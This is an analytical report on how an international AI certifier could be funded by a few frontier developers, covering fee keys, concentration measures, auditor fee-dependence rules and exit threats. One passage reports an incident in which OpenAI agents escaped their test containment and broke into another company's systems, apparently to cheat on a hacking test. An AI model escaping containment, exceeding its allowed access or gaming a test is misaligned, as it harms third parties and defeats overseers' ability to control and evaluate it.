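# Dependence of an International AI Certifier's Budget on a Few Frontier Developers

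## What an international AI certifier would be and who might pay for it

In certification, one party checks another against a written standard and issues a statement that third parties can rely on. Factory owners pay outside auditors to certify their quality controls mainly because buyers will not come and inspect the factories themselves. An AI certifier would test or audit AI developers or their models against a standard and issue certificates that others rely on. It would be most concerned with frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day. There are only a few of these, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

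No international body certifies frontier AI yet. Governments loosely agree that someone independent should verify developers' claims. But according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, they had not settled by November 2026 who would have the power to enforce international rules for autonomous AI systems, or which countries would have a say in setting them.

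The certifier's own staff might do the checking or approve outside auditors to do it. Checking a model means testing it before release for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or at helping someone make a biological weapon. Checking a company means looking at its security controls, staff vetting and handling of accidents. Most of those who rely on the result can't check for themselves, such as a government deciding whether to admit a model to its market or a hospital deciding whether to buy access to one.

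The developer is an unusual payer because it already knows more about its model than an outsider will learn in a month of testing, so it gets little information from certification. It pays for what else the certificate gets it, most obviously permission to sell. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a rule of this kind for the United States in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026). Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and later a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Australia may reach a similar requirement by another route. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, describes a government plan, announced on 10 November 2026, to make every frontier company operating in the country allow independent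 evaluation of its models, with "significant penalties" for refusal. The government has not yet published draft legislation.

One country's certification requirement can have effects well beyond its borders. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) thinks a strict American AI body could become the global standard setter, much as regulators in many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines. He also notes that a government building a powerful model for its own army wouldn't need US customers, and so wouldn't need the certificate.

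Where no law requires a certificate, companies have weaker reasons to pay for one. Hassabis expects the Frontier Lab label to carry "significant prestige", but under his plan a company earns it by building a sufficiently capable model, not by passing the safety review.

### Certifying states or certifying developers

The best-known proposal for an international body is the International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify state jurisdictions rather than developers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the IAIO assess whether a country's own oversight of civilian AI meets an international minimum. The paper based the idea on existing bodies for aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering.

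Trade restrictions would give the certificate its force. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they could also stop selling those countries specialised chips. Trager and colleagues add the option of certifying a state only if it has written these bans into its own law, which would make the scheme much harder to evade. International enforcement normally suffers because each state would rather leave the trouble and expense to others, but under this condition states could avoid enforcing the bans only by acting together.

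National regulators would oversee the firms. Trager and colleagues prefer this to an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), partly because states with leading laboratories would worry less about their technology leaking, and partly because a domestic regulator can respond faster to a violation.

This choice strongly affects the budget. The IAIO would do nothing for OpenAI or Anthropic that it could bill them for, so its natural payers are states. Even its optional programme to monitor firms directly would serve states that lack the capacity to do so themselves. A government could recover the cost from its domestic developers. The money would then still come from the same few firms, but it would pass through a national treasury before reaching the certifier.

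In other designs, the certifier deals directly with developers and can charge them for its services. In *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, Curl (2024) imagines an international body that enforces standards and sells audits to AI companies. Hassabis's body would test models itself, with help from US government agencies and laboratories where national security is involved. However, Curl's version works only if member states pass laws requiring the leading companies to submit to the audits.

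In an intermediate design, the certifier sets the qualifications and private auditors do the work, so most of a developer's money goes to the auditor and the certifier receives only part of it, or none. Some American states are moving toward this design. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that an Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will soon designate and oversee such verifiers. They also describe a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. The draft drew sharp criticism for this and other provisions, and Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it.

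### What it would cost

Curl made an early attempt to estimate what an international AI body would cost. He grouped 20 existing international organisations by function and used their budgets to estimate a range for an AI body with each function. A body that enforces standards would cost about $50 million to $500 million a year. One that only builds scientific consensus, as the UN's climate panel does, would need perhaps $5 million to $50 million, while joint research or a programme to share AI's benefits with poorer countries would cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

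The range spans a factor of ten, so it is a rough forecast, and Curl calls existing budgets "imperfect proxies". It is probably better as a lower bound than an upper bound, because an AI certifier has to run the systems it tests many times, while the IAEA does not have to rent large amounts of computing power to inspect a reactor. When Curl wrote, one national institute was already within the range. The UK's AI Safety Institute had £100 million, about $132 million, while its US counterpart had $10 million. Curl also doubts that money is the main obstacle for an enforcement body. He thinks the obstacle is more likely to be that states which can set standards and export controls with a few allies will see no reason to defer to anyone else.

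His estimate of potential audit revenue is more useful here. He assumes that 45 companies able to build their own foundation models (large general-purpose models) would each pay about $200,000 a year, and rounds the total to $10 million. That is a fifth of what his cheapest enforcement body would cost and 2% of the cost of his most expensive one.

Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a certifier spends $200 million a year. At Curl's price of $200,000 per audit, fees from all 45 companies would cover less than 5% of that budget. Fees from only five frontier developers would come to $1 million, or 0.5%. To raise the whole budget from those five in equal parts, the certifier would have to charge each $40 million, 200 times the audit price. Curl's figure relies on a US Chamber of Commerce estimate for AI audits, and he meant the fees only to defray costs. A thorough test of a frontier model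 surely costs more than $200,000, but it would have to cost enormously more for audit fees to cover the budget. If industry is to fund a certifier on this scale, the certifier will probably have to charge for something besides the audit.

### Four sources of income

A certifier could draw on state assessments, voluntary contributions, fees and levies.

State assessments are the dues that member governments owe under a treaty. Curl regards them as the most stable income and the hardest to obtain, since governments dislike recurring bills that they don't control. He suggests tying the amount to how much each member benefits, as the International Maritime Organization does by charging according to the tonnage of a country's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization by its share of trade. Voluntary contributions are what governments, foundations or companies choose to give, often with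 conditions on how the recipient spends them. They supplied more than 75% of the World Health Organization's budget in Curl's account, and 95% of the International Organization for Migration's in 2024. Curl advises that an AI body should be able to do its core work even if it lost all voluntary contributions.

A fee pays for a service such as an audit, while a levy is owed under a rule whether or not the payer uses a service that year. If a developer releases no new model for eighteen months, a certifier that relies on testing fees earns nothing from it in that time, but one that relies on a levy still gets paid. An international body can impose a levy on a private company only if states give it the authority through national law, or if the company joins as a member and accepts dues by contract.

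Curl's third category, after assessments and voluntary contributions, is "self-funding", which includes audit charges and income such as sales of published standards. He has no separate category for levies on companies. Self-funding has decent precedent as a supplement. The International Organization for Standardization earned nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on standards, and the International Telecommunication Union covered 20.9% of its 2024 budget with publication sales, filing fees and similar income. Such revenue rarely covers a whole budget, and Curl's one example of a fully self-funded institution is the US Federal Reserve, which runs on interest from its own assets. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes Representative Jayapal's framework for a US national AI authority funded by charter fees.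 She has not introduced it as a bill.

A developer could give the certifier the same $40 million as a voluntary contribution, a fee or a levy, but these differ in how easily the developer can stop paying. It can end a voluntary contribution at any time. It can stop paying a fee by not ordering the service, unless some law makes the certificate compulsory. It can stop paying a levy only by getting outside the reach of the rule or breaking it.

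### The body the developers are planning

These questions became less hypothetical on 14 July 2026, when Hassabis published an essay with one sentence about money: "Funding would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry". His reason is that the body would have to attract first-rate technical staff and buy the computing power for large-scale testing.

This is a convincing argument that testing needs a lot of money, but not that the money has to come from the developers. A legislature could appropriate it, and the British institute's budget suggests that at least one government was willing to spend at that level. The more practical reason to charge developers may be the one Kahn gives, that a White House hostile to AI licensing would like a scheme that costs taxpayers nothing.

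Hassabis does not say which companies would pay or by what formula. Under his design, the body would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as frontier-class and exempt all models below them, including most of what start-ups and universities build. If only the companies with frontier-class models pay, as this design suggests, the benchmark scores would also determine which companies pay, and there would be few of them.

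His template was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers in the United States. SiliconANGLE describes it as a nonprofit funded by the companies it regulates and supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The supervision matters as much as the funding. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress, as well as any standards the industry writes for itself, and that the SEC oversees and approves its work.

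Hassabis briefed the Trump administration, rival laboratories and European officials before he published his plan. He told Axios that he wanted the body running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). It would start as an American institution, but he presented it as a first step towards shared international standards. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the plan "thoughtful", and Bloomberg reported, according to Kahn, that the administration was considering a similar body under the SEC.

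The plan then lost its government half. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the change to the failure of a draft executive order to win enough support inside the administration. She adds that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

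Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which also draws on The Information, gives the fullest account of SAFA's planned work. SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. The working group has not agreed on whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members want it to because they believe the US government's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lacks the resources to do the job thoroughly. This decision will largely determine the budget, since testing frontier models takes far more computing power than writing guidelines. Meta has stayed out, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And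 Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026, and no funding terms are public. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed a FINRA for AI as one of several proposed ideas. Two other agreements have appeared, but neither creates a certifier. On 29 September, six US companies, including Meta, signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for outside assessments of their safety practices. It also calls for regular meetings to set standards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. In November, six countries and ten AI companies backed a "Paris call" under which the companies will permit some independent testing. The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed it, and its enforcement is unclear, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international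 declaration on AI safety and security*.

SAFA is an industry-led plan by three American companies, not an international agency. No treaty backs it, and under the reported plan no government would oversee it. It is still the closest thing to a real case, because the companies that need checking would be in charge of setting up the checks and, with no government involved, would presumably pay for most of the work. An international certifier that followed Hassabis's reasoning about cost would be funded by much the same companies, even if states ran it.

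## How concentrated the income would be, and how to measure it

If industry pays for an international certifier, most of the money will come from a handful of companies. The certifier's exposure depends partly on how evenly those companies split the bill, which two numbers describe. The largest payer's share is the fraction of income the certifier would lose if that payer stopped paying. The effective number of payers takes every payer's share into account, and equals one divided by the sum of the squared shares.

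Suppose five developers supply 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of a certifier's income. The squares of these shares (0.09, 0.0625, 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.01) add up to 0.225. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Here it is the probability that two of the certifier's dollars, picked at random, came from the same developer. One divided by 0.225 is about 4.4, so the income is as concentrated as if 4.4 equal companies supplied it, compared with 5 if the five developers contributed equally.

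Either number can mislead without the other. If one developer pays 40% and sixty small companies pay 1% each, the effective number of payers is 6.0, which looks better than the 4.4 in the five-company example. But the certifier would lose 40% of its income if its largest payer left, compared with 30% in that example. Six equal payers would also give an effective number of 6, but none would supply more than 17%.

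Both numbers are also calculated as if the payers were independent, which AI developers often aren't. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power. If the two largest payers in the five-company example always acted together, they would amount to one payer with 55%, and the effective number would drop from 4.4 to 2.7. It's worth doing the calculation with linked payers counted separately and again with them combined.

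### Spreading the bill over many companies

Income would be least concentrated if every company paid the same fee. If 45 companies each paid the $200,000 audit fee that Curl imagined, each would supply about 2.2% of the income and the effective number of payers would be 45, but the total would be only $9 million.

A higher flat fee could raise the whole $200 million budget (the invented figure from earlier), but each of the 45 companies would have to pay $4.4 million. That is twice the $2.2 million that, according to Curl, the average listed company spends each year to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on financial reporting. The fee would be negligible for Google, but a model builder with $20 million in revenue would pay more than a fifth of it.

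A compromise would be to charge the forty smaller companies $200,000 each and divide the rest of the budget among the five largest. The smaller companies would then pay $8 million in total, or 4% of the budget. This would reduce concentration only slightly. The largest payer's share would fall from 30% to 28.8%, and the effective number of payers would rise from 4.4 to 4.8.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) had the same problem when it tried to get more credit rating agencies to pay for its work. ESMA supervises these agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and charges them for the cost. In 2021 it proposed a flat annual fee of €20,000 for agencies with a turnover between €1 million and €10 million, which had previously paid nothing. The European Association of Credit Rating Agencies (2021), a trade body for the smaller agencies, replied that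 about 11 agencies would start paying and would together contribute €220,000, or 2.1% of ESMA's budget for this work. The association had an obvious interest in making the fee look pointless, but its arithmetic is right.

### Dividing the bill by size

The alternative is a fee key, a rule that divides the cost among payers according to some measure of their size. The obvious measures are revenue, capital spending (what a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres) and computing power. Each company's share would depend heavily on the measure chosen, because the companies differ so much. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI. Some developers own their data centres and others mostly rent.

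An invented example shows how much this matters. Companies A and B are conglomerates with total revenue of $400 billion and $200 billion, of which AI models bring in only $20 billion and $5 billion. Labs C, D and E sell only AI and earn $50 billion, $40 billion and $10 billion. A and B spend $200 billion and $140 billion a year on capital. C and D rent most of their computers and spend $10 billion each, while E builds its own data centres and spends $40 billion. A and C each use 30% of the computing power that goes into frontier models, D uses 20%, B uses 15% and E uses 5%.

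| Fee key | A | B | C | D | E | Effective number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 57% | 29% | 7% | 6% | 1% | 2.4 |
| AI revenue | 16% | 4% | 40% | 32% | 8% | 3.4 |
| Capital spending | 50% | 35% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 2.6 |
| Computing power | 30% | 15% | 30% | 20% | 5% | 4.1 |
| Equal shares | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5.0 |

With a budget of $200 million, Lab C would pay $5 million under the capital spending key and $80 million under the AI revenue key. Each company will presumably argue for the key that suits it. Losing A would hurt the certifier most under the total revenue or capital spending key, while losing C would hurt it most under the AI revenue key.

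Capital spending is a flawed measure when one company rents computers from another. If Lab C rents its computers from Company A, their cost appears in A's capital spending, so A pays for the hardware that C uses. Capital spending also rises and falls with the investment cycle. Computing power is probably the closest of these measures to what a certifier cares about, because it affects how capable a model can become. It is also the hardest to check, because developers don't publish audited figures and would have to report their own to the certifier, perhaps with confirmation from whoever rents them the machines.

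Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta publish audited accounts, but these don't show what a frontier model earns. The revenue figures that circulate for OpenAI and Anthropic are unaudited and come from the companies or from unnamed people who have talked to reporters. Most are run rates, meaning a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. A certifier that based its fees on AI revenue would have to require developers to provide better figures.

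The certifier could also divide its fees in proportion to profit, but this would work poorly in an industry where some of the most important companies may be losing money. The EU's supervisory fee for very large online platforms, for example, exempts those that make a loss.

### What happened when ESMA used revenue

ESMA has based its fees for credit rating agencies on revenue for more than a decade. Under the European Commission's 2012 fee regulation, each paying agency owed a share of the bill equal to its share of the paying agencies' combined turnover. ESMA's *Article 19 Registration and supervisory fees* reproduces the legal requirement that the fees "fully cover" what ESMA needs to spend on registering and supervising the agencies.

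Turnover among credit rating agencies in the EU is heavily concentrated. ESMA's *CRA Market Share Report* (2024) gives the 2023 shares as 47.81% for S&P, 30.59% for Moody's and 11.86% for Fitch. The other 16 agencies and groups have less than 10% between them, so the effective number is about 3.0 out of 19. The fees are probably more concentrated than turnover because the small agencies are exempt. If only the three largest paid, in proportion to their turnover, S&P would supply 53% of the fees and the effective number would be 2.4. ESMA's *Technical Advice on Fees Charged to CRAs by ESMA* (2021) counted 19 of 23 agencies below the €10 million exemption threshold, which left four payers.

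ESMA can't do much about the concentration of its income, because its payers are as concentrated as the industry it supervises. To help smaller rating agencies, EU law has since 2013 required a company that hires two or more agencies to consider one with less than 10% of the market, and to document its decision if it doesn't use one. Ten years later, the three largest agencies still had 90% of the turnover. An AI certifier will have even less influence over how many companies can afford to train frontier models.

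Charging by revenue also led to disputes over which revenue should count. ESMA reported a warning from the European Court of Auditors that a group could reduce its fee by moving revenue from its EU agency to a related company outside the EU. The small agencies' association claimed that the largest agencies already earn a lot from subscriptions to their ratings data through companies that ESMA doesn't supervise. Specialist staff at ESMA also had to spend time on requests to deduct particular kinds of income from the total. A certifier that charged by AI revenue would face much worse disputes. If Google puts a model into its search engine, for example, somebody has to decide how much of the advertising money counts as AI revenue. Charging by total revenue avoids this question, but in the invented example Company A would then pay 57% of the bill.

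Audited figures also take time to produce. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1706* (2024) requires ESMA to use accounts from two years before the year it is charging for. This delay hardly matters for a settled business like credit ratings, but it could matter a lot for AI. Suppose Lab C has $50 billion in AI revenue now but had $10 billion two years ago, while the other labs' revenue hasn't changed. The key would set Lab C's share at 12% instead of 40%, and the other four would pay the difference.

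Britain's departure from the EU showed that the concentration measures can miss a large change. The association estimated that it removed about half of the three largest agencies' fee-relevant turnover, and warned that European agencies already paying fees would probably see them double. ESMA answered that the largest agencies would keep paying roughly the same proportion. They could both be right. Suppose a small agency pays 2% of the fees and the large ones pay 98%. If the large ones' turnover halves, the small one's share almost doubles, to 3.9%, while theirs falls only to 96.1%. The effective number of payers barely changes, even though ESMA now has to recover much the same cost from about half the turnover.

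ESMA is less dependent than these shares suggest, because supervising rating agencies is only part of its work. The association put the agencies' fees at €10.5 million of the €18.5 million that ESMA expected in 2021 from all the firms it supervises, and ESMA also has income other than fees. If S&P stopped paying, the rating agency programme would lose around half its funding, but ESMA as a whole would lose a much smaller share. A body that only certifies frontier AI would have no other programmes to rely on.

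### The same payment seen from both sides

In the five-company example, the largest payer supplies 30% of a $200 million budget, or $60 million a year. If that developer has revenue of $65 billion, the fee is about 0.09% of its revenue. The fee's share of the certifier's budget is therefore about 325 times its share of the developer's revenue. If the certifier spends $300,000 a year on each employee (another invented figure), the fee pays for 200 employees.

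The fee would be very small by regulatory standards. In its 2021 advice, ESMA proposed that mid-sized rating agencies pay 0.5% of their revenue. At that rate, a developer with revenue of $65 billion would owe $325 million, which is more than the certifier's whole budget.

This is partly reassuring, because a developer has little financial reason to fight over such a small bill. But any dispute would probably be about what the certifier decides, or how quickly, because these matter much more to the developer than the fee. The developer earns $178 million a day, nearly as much as the certifier spends in a year. If a one-month delay to a new model cost it just 1% of that month's revenue, it would lose $54 million, almost as much as its annual fee. If it stopped paying because of a decision it disliked, the certifier would have to find the money elsewhere or lay people off, while the developer's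 accounts would hardly change.

Doubling all its fees would not make the certifier less dependent on its largest payer, which would still supply 30% of its income. The certifier would also have twice as many salaries to pay from that income.

### The auditors' 15% rule

Companies pay their own auditors, so accountants have had to decide how much income from one client is too much. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes an ethics code for auditors around the world. Its *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021) takes the position that a fee negotiated with and paid by the client always gives the auditor some reason to go easy on it. Depending on a large client makes this worse, because an auditor that fears losing the client is also easier to intimidate.

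The strictest limits apply to "public interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. If one such client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must have an outside accountant review its work before it issues the second year's opinion, provided the review would reduce the threat to its independence to an acceptable level. After five years in a row above 15%, the firm must stop auditing the client unless there is a compelling public interest reason to continue, such as a lack of other firms able to do the job. A regulator or professional body must then agree to the firm staying, and an outside accountant must review every further audit before the firm signs it.

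Clients that are not public interest entities have a looser limit of 30%, which leads to an outside review after five years but never forces the auditor to leave. The code still included the five-year limit for public interest entities when South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, published its *Summary of Prohibitions in the IESBA Code Applicable to Audits of PIEs* (2024). British standards are stricter. They treat up to 5% from a listed client as normal and call for further steps above that, according to *Fee dependency limits*, a guide from ICAEW, the accountancy institute for England and Wales.

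A certifier needs at least seven payers to keep each one within the 15% limit, because six equal payers would each contribute 16.7%. Seven equal payers would each contribute 14.3%, but if any of the seven pays less than 10%, at least one other has to pay more than 15%. In the five-company example, three payers are over the limit and a fourth is exactly at it.

If fewer than seven developers pay, the certifier can keep each one within 15% of its income only by finding other money. Five developers paying equally could supply at most 75% of the $200 million budget, so states or other funders would have to contribute at least $50 million. If the five instead split the industry contribution 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, the largest would stay within the limit only if industry supplied no more than half the budget. Curl cites a proposal by the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas to cap the share of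 a programme's budget that any one donor may supply. With so few payers, a 15% cap would mean using public money.

The 15% figure is a convention from a market with several audit firms. Fee dependence is a concern mainly because a client that dislikes its auditor can hire another. If certification is compulsory and the law recognises only one certifier, a developer can't switch to a rival, so 15% is probably stricter than necessary. In a voluntary scheme, a developer can stop seeking certification, so 15% could well be too lenient.

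The five-year remedy doesn't carry over either, because a sole certifier can't resign from a developer without leaving it uncertified. The code makes an exception where no other firm can do the work, and a sole certifier would fall under it. It could still use the part of the rule that provides for outside review of each decision. The code also counts it in an auditor's favour if an independent third party, such as a regulator, sets the fee. A levy fixed by states would meet that description, unlike a price the certifier negotiates with each developer.

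### A body with two payers

The International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO), an intergovernmental body with 112 member states, depends on far fewer than seven companies. It checks that satellite companies provide the distress communications that ships rely on in an emergency, and the companies it oversees pay for this work. In 2019 it oversaw only Inmarsat, whose fee covered the full cost according to IMSO's accounts for that year, so the effective number of payers was exactly 1. Iridium has since become the second company it oversees.

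IMSO's *General Information and Financial Statements* (2026) put income for the satellite work at £958,365 in 2025, about two-thirds of the organisation's £1.45 million total. The two companies contributed about nine-tenths of the £958,365. IMSO publishes only their combined figure, but if they paid equal amounts, each supplied about 30% of IMSO's total income. Most of the rest came from fees for auditing the data centres of a ship-tracking system, which national governments generally fund.

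IMSO's Assembly of member states sets its budgets, but management also agrees detailed budgets with the parties that fund the organisation. IMSO then compares what the satellite companies paid with what the work cost, and whichever side owes the difference pays it. In 2025 the companies had overpaid by £360,904. This arrangement is fair to them, but it means that IMSO saves very little. At the end of that year, its contingency reserve for the satellite work was £30,000, about twelve days of spending.

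At the end of 2024, IMSO also held £100,000 that it could use only for arbitration or other legal proceedings to enforce its agreement with Inmarsat. Inmarsat signed a new agreement in September 2025, and the fund no longer appeared in the accounts at the end of that year.

IMSO is decent evidence that an international body can keep going for years with one or two industry payers, but much weaker evidence that such a body stays strict, since the accounts can't show whether the staff ever went easy on Inmarsat. IMSO also works in easier conditions than an AI certifier would. Its work costs little, and the agreements oblige the companies to pay. The companies also have good reason to want recognition, because passenger ships and larger cargo ships on international voyages must carry equipment that works with a recognised system. A third provider, China's BeiDou, has been paying IMSO to evaluate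 its service but still lacks IMSO's letter of compliance. If it gets one, the effective number of payers could rise to at most 3.

### Dependence on credits and model access

A company could also give an AI certifier things other than money, mainly computing power, credits (a prepaid allowance for using the company's models) and access to models that the public can't use. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes a new British institution that will depend on all three. The lab will use AI to detect disease outbreaks earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. It will be an independent non-profit with technical staff and a public mission, as a certifier might be, though it won't certify anyone.

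The British government is putting in £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and will also give the lab access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support. At face value, each of the three supplies a third of the total, so the effective number of funders is 3.0.

But face value may overstate what the credits are worth. The lab can't use them to pay salaries and can spend them only with the company that issued them. They also cost the company less than their face value, since it makes the product itself. If each pound of company support is worth 50 pence to the lab, the government's share rises to half and each company's falls to a quarter. The effective number of payers then drops to 2.7, even though the lab has become less dependent on the companies. This is another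 case where the measure should be reported with the shares.

Contributions like these could undo much of what a careful fee key achieves. The certifier with a $200 million budget has five developers paying 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. If the largest payer added $60 million in computing credits and the next largest added $40 million, the largest would supply 40% of the certifier's total resources, counting the credits at face value, and the effective number of payers would fall from 4.4 to 3.5. The published fee shares would not change.

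A certifier could avoid some of this by renting its own computers, although several of the large cloud companies also develop frontier models or have invested in companies that do. Model access is different because only the developer can supply it. If Anthropic withdraws its money, other developers or governments can make up the loss, but if it withdraws access to an unreleased model, the certifier can't test that model at any price. For access, the effective number of suppliers is always 1, even if all 45 of Curl's companies pay their fees. To measure its dependence, a certifier would have to list, for each developer, the access that only that developer can give and whether that access depends on a law, a contract or only the company's goodwill.

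## Leaving the scheme: exit and relocation

In the five-company example, the largest payer supplies $60 million of the certifier's $200 million budget. If that company stops paying, the certifier's options depend on the reason.

### How a certifier loses a payer

A company that never joins does the least financial damage to the certifier, which never hired staff in expectation of its fees. It does more harm to the companies that joined, which split the certifier's costs among fewer payers and compete with a rival that can release models without waiting for a certificate.

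A company that joins and later leaves takes away money that the certifier has already committed to salaries and computers. A company can also leave partially. Hassabis's plan would require review only for models deployed in the US market, so a developer could keep certifying the models it sells while using its most capable one internally without review. The certifier's oversight would shrink significantly even if it lost little income. According to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, the most severe AI incident of summer 2026 happened during testing, when OpenAI agents escaped their containment environment and broke into another company's systems, apparently to cheat on a test of their hacking skills.

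A company can exit the scheme by relocating the regulated activity, or its legal home, to a place that doesn't require the certificate. It then carries on much the same business under another authority. Sometimes this requires no physical move, as when an American bank changes its supervisor by changing its type of charter.

Governments can also force out a payer that wants to stay. If a country imposes sanctions on a developer, a certifier based there may have no legal way to take the developer's money. This hasn't happened in AI, but US export controls have disrupted an AI developer's sales. TechCentral, a South African news site, reports that in June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put two new Anthropic models under export controls days after their launch. Anthropic switched both off for customers everywhere and restored them two weeks later, after negotiations. A two-week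 interruption would barely affect a certifier that charged for each test, but a year-long ban could cost it most of that developer's fees, which it couldn't recover by offering a discount.

The certifier can also lose payers that never decided to leave the scheme. If five developers each pay a flat $40 million a year and two of them merge, the certifier loses $40 million a year, even though it probably has nearly as many models to test. If fees depend on revenue or computing power instead, the merged company would owe about what the two owed separately, so the certifier's income would stay about the same but come from fewer payers. A developer can also go bankrupt and leave its last bill unpaid, while hospitals and governments keep using its models and nobody pays to check them.

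A developer can also leave the scheme by falling behind the frontier. If Hassabis's body raised the benchmark scores that define a frontier-class model whenever the best models improved, slower companies would fall below the threshold and stop paying. If it kept the scores fixed, more companies would cross the threshold every year. A certifier short of money would therefore have a financial reason, unrelated to safety, to keep the threshold low.

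### When a threat to leave is believable

A developer that dislikes a decision can threaten to leave. The threat is credible if the developer's outside option (what it could still do without the certificate) is better than staying, after counting the cost of moving and any benefits that customers, insurers and governments would withdraw.

The largest payer in the earlier example has an invented revenue of $65 billion a year and pays an annual fee of $60 million. If certification also delays one model by a month each year, and this costs $54 million, or 1% of a month's revenue, leaving would save the developer $114 million a year. If moving costs $250 million in legal work, new offices and replacing staff who refuse to go, that is $50 million a year over five years. The developer then gains by leaving only if it loses less than $64 million a year in profit from customers. If half of its revenue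 is profit, this equals $128 million of sales, or 0.2% of the total. Losing a few large customers who insisted on the certificate would be enough to make leaving unprofitable, so the threat to leave would not be credible.

The delay can matter much more than the fee. If the delay cost 10% of a month's revenue instead of 1%, the developer would gain by leaving unless it lost at least about 1.7% of its sales as a result. Waiving the whole fee would only lower that threshold to about 1.5%. A certifier that wants to keep such a developer will probably do better by working quickly than by charging less.

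How easily a developer can leave the scheme depends on how much other people care about the certificate, and nobody knows that for AI. A hospital might refuse to buy an uncertified model. An insurer might charge the model's developer more, or refuse to cover damage the model causes. Governments are large customers and could make the certificate a condition of their contracts. Lawsuits could also raise its value. In late 2026 California sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public and building models without adequate safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. A developer facing such a suit would probably want to show the court an independent certificate.

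### A certificate that opens a market

A threat to relocate is weakest when large markets require the certificate for sale, because the requirement then applies wherever the developer is based. Hassabis wants his rule to cover every frontier model, whatever country it comes from, so a developer that moved from San Francisco to Dubai would still need the certificate to sell in the United States. Moving would only let it avoid rules that depend on where a company trains its models or is legally based, such as a levy on domestic developers. If the United States accounted for 40% of the hypothetical developer's revenue, leaving the scheme would mean giving up $26 billion a year to avoid a $60 million fee.

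A developer won't leave while the certification requirement lasts, but governments can drop the requirement, and persuading a government to drop it costs much less than giving up that country's market. Scripps News, citing Politico, says that in a phone call in summer 2026 Zuckerberg advised President Trump against an industry standards body. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, notes that each time Washington proposed a compulsory review of AI models, the review ended up voluntary.

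Other governments could impose the requirement instead. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the members of the EU to open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. There is some support for this. Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September, although calling for oversight is a much smaller step than restricting market access.

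An American developer would find it very hard to give up all of these markets at once, but it could leave any one of the smaller ones fairly easily. A government whose companies already relied on a popular model would be tempted to exempt that model. A certifier that depended on such a coalition would lose income whenever a member granted an exemption.

### The Metals Company's move to a US permit

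Deep-sea mining is a useful case because a company bypassed an international body when a powerful government offered it another route. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) controls mining on the seabed beyond national waters under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States never joined that treaty, and a 1980 US law allows the government to license US citizens to mine there. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wants to collect metal-rich nodules from the Pacific floor, turned to the US route in early 2025, after the ISA's negotiations over mining rules had stalled, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026).

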